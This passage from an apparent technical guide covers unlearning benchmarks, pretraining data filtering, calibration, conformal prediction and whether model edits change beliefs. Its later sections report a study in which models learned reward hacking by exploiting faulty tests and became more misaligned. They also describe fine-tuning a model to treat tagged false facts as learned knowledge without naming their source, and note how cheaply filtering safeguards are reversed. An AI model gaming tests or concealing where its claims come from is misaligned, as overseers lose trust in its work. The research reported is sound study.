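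| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 1 | 0.614 | 0.408 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁻²² | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Gradient difference | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 | 0.002 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.041 |
| IKE, wrong answers | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| WISE, wrong answers | 10⁻⁶ | 0.603 | 0.982 |

Two editors passed where the older unlearning methods failed, but neither result helps the patient much. ROME wrecked the model, which is unsurprising after 400 edits. IKE left every weight unchanged, so anyone who removes the examples from the prompt can recover the information about the authors. WISE preserved utility because the version Hossain and Kagal tested didn't apply its edits when the model wrote answers. They didn't test methods that solve for many edits together, which might have done less damage than ROME.

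Newer unlearning methods do better than older ones. No baseline in *TOFU* achieved a forget quality above 0.01, even when forgetting only 1% of the data, while utility looked stable. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still found the traditional losses below its threshold of 0.1. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) approximates second derivatives, like the H in certified removal, and reports the best forget quality so far while preserving utility at 10%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) restricts its changes to a null space, as AlphaEdit does, and beats other methods at 1% and 5%.

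A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference. With the 40 questions at 1%, two distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points at their widest gap and still pass. With the 400 questions at 10%, the limit is under 10 points. Increases in very small p-values can also exaggerate progress. *Stable Forgetting* reports gains of up to eleven orders of magnitude, but a rise from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻² would still fail the test.

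A low overlap isn't necessarily good either. The model that never saw the authors scores 0.408, because it guesses in the right style. Scores near zero usually mean the model is producing nonsense, as *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* points out, and if the nonsense about one patient is conspicuous, it could reveal that the pharmacy had removed something. The model also learns TOFU's facts in a last round of fine-tuning, so a method that removes them may not remove facts learned in pre-training.

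### MUSE and WMDP

*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether it shows signs of having been trained on it. It also measures general usefulness and how well a method handles large and repeated removal requests. Most of the eight methods it originally tested reduced recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. *Stable Forgetting* has since reported strong results on MUSE with adapters that keep the weights bounded.

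GPT-4 wrote each question from an excerpt and had to ask something that common knowledge couldn't answer. This condition is hard to meet with famous books. Qiu and colleagues ask whether unlearning Harry Potter should also remove what a model learned from fan sites and blogs, a question MUSE can't resolve. They also doubt whether tests for traces of training data suit large language models, because such tests typically require training many comparison models.

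WMDP tests whether a model has lost knowledge of a subject, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model without this knowledge should score about 25%, the same as random guessing. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that knows no biology could therefore appear to have dangerous knowledge, and a model whose score drops to 25% may have stopped using this shortcut while keeping the knowledge. To address this, the researchers kept only 868 biology questions that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test that scores each answer without showing the alternatives.

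All three benchmarks share a further limit, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the knowledge.

### Leaving the data out from the start

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving dangerous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version sent those documents to a small classifier, which could restore any it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

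The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. On questions about the missing material, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of that material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the input.

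Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, though token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology.

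*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used some of the removed documents, taking one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training. The ordinary steps presumably repair much of the damage that gradient ascent does on its own. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct test answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical fine-tuning it took to bring the loss on medical articles back to the unfiltered model's level.

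| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU gave the worst medical score and almost no lasting protection. Recovery took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Even so, training one of these small models on 2 million tokens takes about half a minute on one processor, so none of them is secure against someone who has the missing text.

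Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, which made the larger ones clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80. They also estimate that reversing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost someone with suitable data and fine-tuning skills less than $100. Filtering is still the best available protection for a model with public weights, but so far it only makes an attack slightly more expensive.

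It also comes too late for a model that already exists. Pre-training the pharmacy's model again would cost roughly $2.5 million at $2 per processor-hour.

### The patient's record

| Yardstick | Retraining without the record | Unlearning loss | Filtering before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Replaces the affected weights | Overwrites existing weights or trains an adapter | Changes what the first training run learns |
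| Goal | Remove a record's influence | Suppress records or a subject | Prevent a subject from being learned |
| Data | The original data without the record | Data to forget and data to keep | The whole corpus, and a way to recognise unwanted text |
| Persistence | Permanent in the weights | The same, unless in a separate adapter | Permanent, but later training can add the knowledge |
| Scope | The whole model, one shard or an adapter | The whole model, a few layers or an adapter | The whole model |
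| Cost | 6N operations per token of the affected training | A short training run, plus tests | Under 1% on top of pre-training in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Guarantee | Exact, if the owner finds every copy and restarts from weights the record never touched | Test scores | Absence of the documents the filter caught; test scores for the knowledge |

The pharmacy's case is easy because it took an open model and trained it further on its own notes. The notes were never public, so the original weights should contain nothing from them. The engineer can download those weights again, delete the patient's record from the notes and repeat the training. If the notes come to 10 million tokens, this takes about 20 minutes. This is exact unlearning for anything in the notes, and it is so quick that SISA would be pointless.

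The adapters were built on the old weights, so the engineer should retrain them on the new model. The engineer should also check the preference pairs, because the old assistant wrote many of the answers and may have quoted the record. The engineer must also delete the old checkpoints and backups. Before the new run, the engineer should strip names and addresses from all the notes, a modest form of filtering that may prevent another complaint.

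The pharmacy should test the new model with questions about the patient and keep a log for an auditor of the starting weights, the code and a fingerprint of each data file. If it had trained a supplier's closed model and couldn't start again from clean weights, its only evidence of removal would be an unlearning loss and some test scores, and it should tell the patient so.

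## The case for correcting only the confidence: calibration

Whatever the engineer changes, the pharmacy's assistant will still make some mistakes. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If every answer comes with the same 95% confidence, a pharmacist who wants to catch the 300 errors has to check everything. If instead the assistant accurately gives 500 answers 98% confidence and the other 500 42%, the first group contains only 10 errors, and the pharmacist can catch the other 290 by checking the second group. Accurate confidence figures therefore make the assistant much more useful without improving its answers.

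Calibration tries to make the figures accurate. Its simplest methods leave all the weights and all the answers as they were.

### Measuring the error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if this holds at every confidence level p:

probability that an answer is right, given confidence p = p

With a limited number of answers, nobody can check every level separately. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

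ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For example, take ten answers in two groups:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.30 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.10 |

Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If four of the 50% answers had been right instead of two, both groups would have a gap of 0.30, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.30. But if those same ten answers were in a single group, the average confidence and the share right would both be 70%, and the ECE would be zero.

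A low ECE also doesn't make the confidence informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also use AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ten answers in the table score 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get if the model stated 50% every time.

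### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits, the scores that go into the softmax function, by the same positive number, T. If two possible answers have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. With T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The first answer is still more probable, as it would be for any T.

To choose T, the engineer finds the value that gives the lowest average loss on questions that have known answers and were not used in training. Suppose the logits are 2 and 0 on every question and the model is right 73% of the time. Then T = 2 lowers the average loss from 0.67 to its minimum of 0.58.

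Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested this on image and document classifiers. One image network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding T took about ten steps and a fraction of a second. A more flexible method, which trains a matrix to transform the logits, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of held-out examples.

They also suggest why large networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by making its probabilities more extreme.

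A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about doses and underconfident about opening hours. The correction also depends on later questions resembling the held-out ones used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted.

Temperature scaling is more accurately described as changing the output probabilities than the weights, because its fitted parameter, T, is not part of the network. Afdideh and colleagues list calibration among the techniques that update weights, although they give temperature scaling as an example and describe its scope as a separate module with the base model unchanged. Their label does suit methods that train a model to state its confidence more accurately.

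### Three kinds of confidence

A language model's confidence can mean its token probabilities, the number it writes when asked how sure it is, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

Token probabilities work well when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used them on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. In free text, the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "3 g", "3 grams" and "no more than 3 g a day", so the probability of any single wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

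Stated confidence can be used even with closed models, because it doesn't require access to the probabilities. But the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may depend more on the prompt than on how likely the answer is to be right.

Measuring agreement between answers deals with the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, generated 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers give a maximum of 3 grams in some form, the confidence is 70%. The drawback is that this requires generating 50 answers to each question.

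### What alignment does to calibration

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but that alignment training made it much less so. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated, as measured by agreement, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but badly calibrated after further training with DPO.

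The explanation starts from the pre-training loss. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer in all its wordings would reduce the loss. Pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement if the model's activations contain enough information to predict, before the first token, which answers it is likely to give. The link between calibration and the absence of such improvements is a theorem, while the claim that pre-training finds them is a plausible assumption with experimental support.

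Rewarding correct answers, by contrast, can make a model more consistent than it is accurate. If a model gives dose A in 60% of its answers and dose B in 40%, and A is right on 60% of such questions, the average reward is highest when the model always gives A. Its repeated answers then agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning can also spoil calibration, because the model may be unable to predict its final answer before working it out. Pre-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on maths problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when fewer than half of the attempts produced it.

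Studies from 2026 find large differences in stated confidence between current models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which were practically impossible to look up. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both about 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Brier scores partly reflect accuracy, so these figures don't rank the models on calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories despite its good score.

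*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on almost every question but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer proprietary models' judgements agree better with their stated confidence than those of earlier generations. This makes the newer models more consistent, but they can still be overconfident.

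Overconfidence can be far greater on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%), giving an ECE of 0.513. The estimates were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

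None of these 2026 studies compares a model before and after alignment, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from alignment. They do show that an aligned model can be well calibrated, but isn't always.

### Putting confidence into the reward

An engineer can also train a model to state better confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence q, and then give it this reward:

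reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.43 on average by stating 95% confidence and 0.49 by stating 70%.

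Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the separate point for a right answer, the model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic loss would bring the same problem back, because that penalty is unbounded and can outweigh the point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

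Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on that set and on six others:

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
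| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for right answers has an ECE of 0.37, equal to both its error rate and its Brier score, so it must have stated almost 100% confidence every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA improved only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

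On maths, training with RLCR instead of the ordinary reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with RLCR alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that the drop was caused by forgetting during fine-tuning.

Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. With the ordinary reward, the analysis reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR, which changes the reward, reached 0.09 without the analysis and used less than half as many tokens as it did with the analysis.

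An average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) later extended the method by also using confidence stated during the model's reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) moved it from one answer with one confidence towards a distribution over several answers.

### A guarantee from 99 cases

Even perfect calibration doesn't assure that an answer is right. *DiCal* (2026), which recalibrates post-trained models without changing their parameters, comes with a warning that better calibration may make people trust answers that are still wrong. Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. If α is the error rate the engineer will accept, it ensures that:

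probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the assistant chooses between listed doses and the pharmacy wants 90% coverage. The engineer takes 99 questions with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right dose. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, say 0.85. For a new question, the software returns the set of doses with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 60% to 3 grams, 25% to 4 grams, 10% to 2 grams and 5% to 1 gram, the set contains 3 and 4 grams.

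The proof assumes that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will produce large sets. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a set with several answers as uncertainty, a single answer as confidence, and an empty set as a sign that the case is unlike any of the known categories.

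Exchangeability can easily fail at a pharmacy. When a new guideline changes the right answers, the old cases no longer represent the new ones. The stored scores also go out of date when the model changes.

### From listed doses to free text

An assistant that writes open-ended answers can't score every possible one, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) samples answers to build a set that, with high probability, contains at least one acceptable response. This suits a pharmacist who can choose between drafts better than one who wants a single answer.

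*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes software that splits a single answer into separate claims, gives each an uncertainty score, and deletes those that score at or above a threshold. To set the threshold with 99 checked answers, the engineer can record the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim in each answer, or infinity if every claim is true, and use the tenth smallest of these numbers. By the same ranking argument, there is at least a 90% probability that every claim left in a new answer is true.

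The guarantee is only as reliable as the check that decides which claims are true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes using another language model to test whether a reference text supports each claim. An empty answer would count as a success because it contains no false claims. Deleting claims can also be dangerous. For example, if "Take up to 3 grams a day, but less with kidney disease" loses its second claim, the remaining answer may be true and still harm a patient.

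The coverage is also an average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are routine and have 95% coverage, while the other 10% concern patients with kidney disease and have 45%. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though it fails on 55% of the questions about the patients most at risk. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes a stronger guarantee that also requires the target coverage within each chosen subgroup. Someone still has to choose the subgroups, and no finite list covers every individual case.

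The guarantee also averages over the choice of the 99 cases. True coverage for any one selection typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and an unlucky selection makes the threshold too low. *Conformal Language Modeling* addresses this by also specifying the probability that the calibration cases yield a threshold with the promised coverage.

### The overconfident assistant

| Yardstick | Temperature scaling | Confidence reward (RLCR) | Conformal prediction |
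|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Rescales the output probabilities | Updates weights or an adapter | Selects answers or claims after the model has scored or written them |
| Goal | Accurate confidence | Accurate answers and confidence | A chosen error rate |
| Data | A few hundred questions with known answers | Thousands of questions with checkable answers | About a hundred or more cases like the future ones |
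| Persistence | Until someone replaces T | Permanent, or until someone replaces the adapter | Until someone replaces the threshold |
| Scope | None of the model's structure | The whole model or an added module | None of the model's structure |
| Cost | Under a second to fit, almost nothing per question | About 10N operations per generated token | Sorting the scores, plus any extra sampling or checking |
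| Guarantee | The same top answer; test scores for the confidence | Test scores | Average coverage, if the cases are exchangeable |

The pharmacy's assistant states 95% confidence but is right about 70% of the time. Temperature scaling won't fix this directly, because the model writes the 95% as text, and scaling doesn't change which tokens are most probable.

The simplest correction is a lookup table. If pharmacists grade 300 answers that came with 95% confidence and find 210 correct, the software can display 70% instead, give or take about 5 points. But if nearly every answer comes with 95% confidence, almost all of them will now show 70%, and pharmacists still won't know which ones to check.

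The engineer therefore needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. The engineer could generate ten answers and count how many agree on the dose. At 300 tokens each, the nine extra answers take about 4.3 × 10¹³ operations, which more than doubles the computation per question. Another signal is whether the search found a current dosing entry, which requires no extra computation. A small logistic regression can combine the two signals into a probability. Marking 500 answers at two minutes each would take the pharmacists about 17 hours and cost $1,000. The engineer could use 300 of the marked answers to fit the regression and 200 to test it.

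The test should report doses separately from opening hours and list every wrong dose that received high confidence. When confidence falls below a cut-off the pharmacists choose, the screen should show the guideline with a prompt to check it. The engineer should do this work after the new adapters, documents and edits are in place, and repeat it whenever one of them changes.

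## Does a changed answer mean changed knowledge?

Suppose the engineer edits the painkiller's maximum dose in the weights, and the assistant now answers "3 grams a day" whenever someone asks. A pharmacist then asks it to plan a week of pain relief for a patient, and the plan adds up to 4 grams a day.

This edit succeeded by the usual editing scores. Some researchers would accept that result because they think all an engineer can do is change a model's answers to the questions that matter. To them, a bad plan only means that the test should have included plans. Others think a model has learned a fact only if it reasons from the fact and keeps to it when someone objects. Their best argument is that nobody can list every question in advance, so it matters whether the untested answers change along with the tested ones.

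People on the second side often write that a model "believes" a fact, usually in a modest sense. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), for example, use the word in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* to mean that a model behaves as if the fact were true.

### Why one new answer settles so little

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to name English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also answered "English" when completing a sentence about what her mother tongue is *not*. All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Edited models also did much worse when asked whether the new statement was true or false. The likely reason is that the edit ties "English" to the name, and the words in between have little effect. Even models edited with the negated sentence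 answered "English" to the ordinary question.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found something similar with MEMIT. When they asked about a different property of the edited subject, the model ranked the new answer above the right one in 70 to 75% of cases. This is like the pharmacy's assistant answering "3 grams" when asked about the drug's side effects.

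They trace the problem to the fact that different weight changes can satisfy the same edit. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a = 4 and b = 0, and answers the direct question with a + b but plans a patient's week using a alone. The edit requires a + b = 3. Lowering a to 3 also corrects the plan, while lowering b to −1 leaves the plan at 4 grams. A real model has far more possible solutions, and which one results depends on the editing method and the model's earlier training, because the edit contains no information about plans.

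But if a model reasons in steps, the edit may not have to change every related answer directly. The model can first write down the edited maximum dose and then work out the plan from it. Ye and colleagues applied classic editing methods to recent models and found that the models, when used as ordinary chatbots, often combined the new fact with other knowledge correctly. Earlier tests had mostly asked models to complete a sentence, which gave them no room to work in steps.

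This is good news for editing, but *CRANE* (2026) reports that edits to models that reason about images and text fail in ways the standard scores don't detect, because those scores don't measure the reasoning. Luo and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning can help a model apply an edit but may bring back more of the old knowledge.

### Twenty-four false facts

The most thorough test of implanted facts so far comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They used false facts, since a model that already knows a true fact would pass without any change. The 24 facts came in four degrees of plausibility:

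| Kind of fact | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
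| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, reasons and consequences. They tried to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit.

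The third way was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. The engineer puts the same marker at the start of every document, excludes the marker from the loss, and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tends to mention the fact in unrelated conversations. The engineer then trains a LoRA adapter on the mixture, here 40,000 of each, to predict the next token as in pre-training.

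One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a bakery, or roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

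For the third test, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. A standard probe is trained on general knowledge and then applied to the implanted fact. For the adversarial probes, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects they had left alone, and looked for any single direction in the activations that separated true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

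| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed | Detected as false |
| AlphaEdit | Failed | Failed | Failed | Detected as false |
| Generated documents | Mostly passed | Passed, except on some absurd claims | Mostly passed | Only the most plausible facts escaped |

The prompts did well on generality because the model could use the false fact like any other text in its input. But the weights still held the true fact, and the false one was only in the input. When someone told the model to doubt what it had been taught, that instruction counteracted the prompt, and the model went back to its old answer.

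Training on generated documents changes the weights using text that presents the fact in many contexts. One document states the baking temperature, another assumes it in a recipe, and a third mentions its effect on ovens. Predicting all of this text well is easier for a model that uses the fact generally than for one that has memorised a sentence. Training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well than training on varied documents, which supports this explanation. The documents also spell out consequences that a one-sentence edit doesn't specify.

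Absurd claims are harder to implant because they conflict with so much else the model has learned. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning made little difference to the implanted facts overall, and the model seldom changed its answer once it had reached one.

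The results for AlphaEdit somewhat understate what editing can do, because editing was designed for short facts about a named subject, not for a story cut into sentences. Llama 3.3 also isn't one of the newer reasoning models that handled edits well when used as chatbots. The adversarial probe can detect a false fact without showing that the model disbelieves it. It seems to have relied partly on words expressing surprise, which are more common in generated documents than in ordinary web pages.

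### A belief that didn't steer later training

If a model has really absorbed an idea, the idea should also affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the grading to get a reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become worse in unrelated ways, such as helping people misuse them. Training with a prompt that presents the exploits as acceptable largely prevents this wider damage.

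Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 generated documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and so passed behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat. It ended up more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

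Documents could change the effect of later training when they created a new association. A second experiment trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but do not easily override an old one.

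This result comes from one model in one training environment, and an attitude to cheating differs from a belief about a baking temperature. Still, it seriously weakens the case for treating the behavioural tests as proof of a deep change. It also reverses the earlier ranking, because here a prompt worked where documents failed.

### One model for any fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed between two tags in its prompt. Each training example puts a false fact in the tags, followed by a document written as if the fact were true, and the loss covers only the document. After training on thousands of these facts, the model should treat whatever is in the tags as something it learned in earlier training.

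An answer counts as a success if it follows the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt, even in the reasoning. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, Qwen3-8B initially scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised this to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, so each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1. The initial score was so low partly because the original model, when it accepted a tagged fact, nearly always mentioned where the fact came from, which is what a pharmacist would want it to do.

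The change is weaker when a user challenges it. After two objections, the trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model. Models trained separately on each fact kept to it more often than either. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After enough training, that model followed about 90% of the facts, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly responding to the tag.

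A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for following the fact and never naming the prompt as its source. This raised the scores further, and the model kept to the fact in 55% of the conversations with objections. But the reward is almost the same as the main measure, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tags, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge.

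They therefore looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer were ones such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. The model trained on tagged documents averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so it showed almost no sign of treating the false fact differently.

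This is better evidence than the scores after reinforcement learning, because nobody trained the model against the lens, but it isn't conclusive. In a separate check, the trained models also showed much less of this signal for false statements outside the tags, with the count falling from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Training may have made the model less inclined to check anything in its system prompt, which isn't quite the same as accepting a particular fact.

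### Linked facts that come apart

The same question applies to removing knowledge. A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold related facts that imply it.

Luo and colleagues compared the editing method AlphaEdit with the unlearning method ReLearn on 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to arrange facts from economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts down to single entities, and changed facts at each level using 1 to 10,000 training examples. Editing tended to spread too far and alter related facts, while unlearning tended not to spread far enough.

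The models were most clearly inconsistent on reversed questions. As the training data grew, success on the direct question levelled off or fell, while the models kept giving the old fact when the question was reversed. For example, a model might name Lyon when asked for the capital of France, but still name France when asked which country has Paris as its capital. In open-ended answers, the old knowledge still appeared in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. Contradictions appeared in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning.

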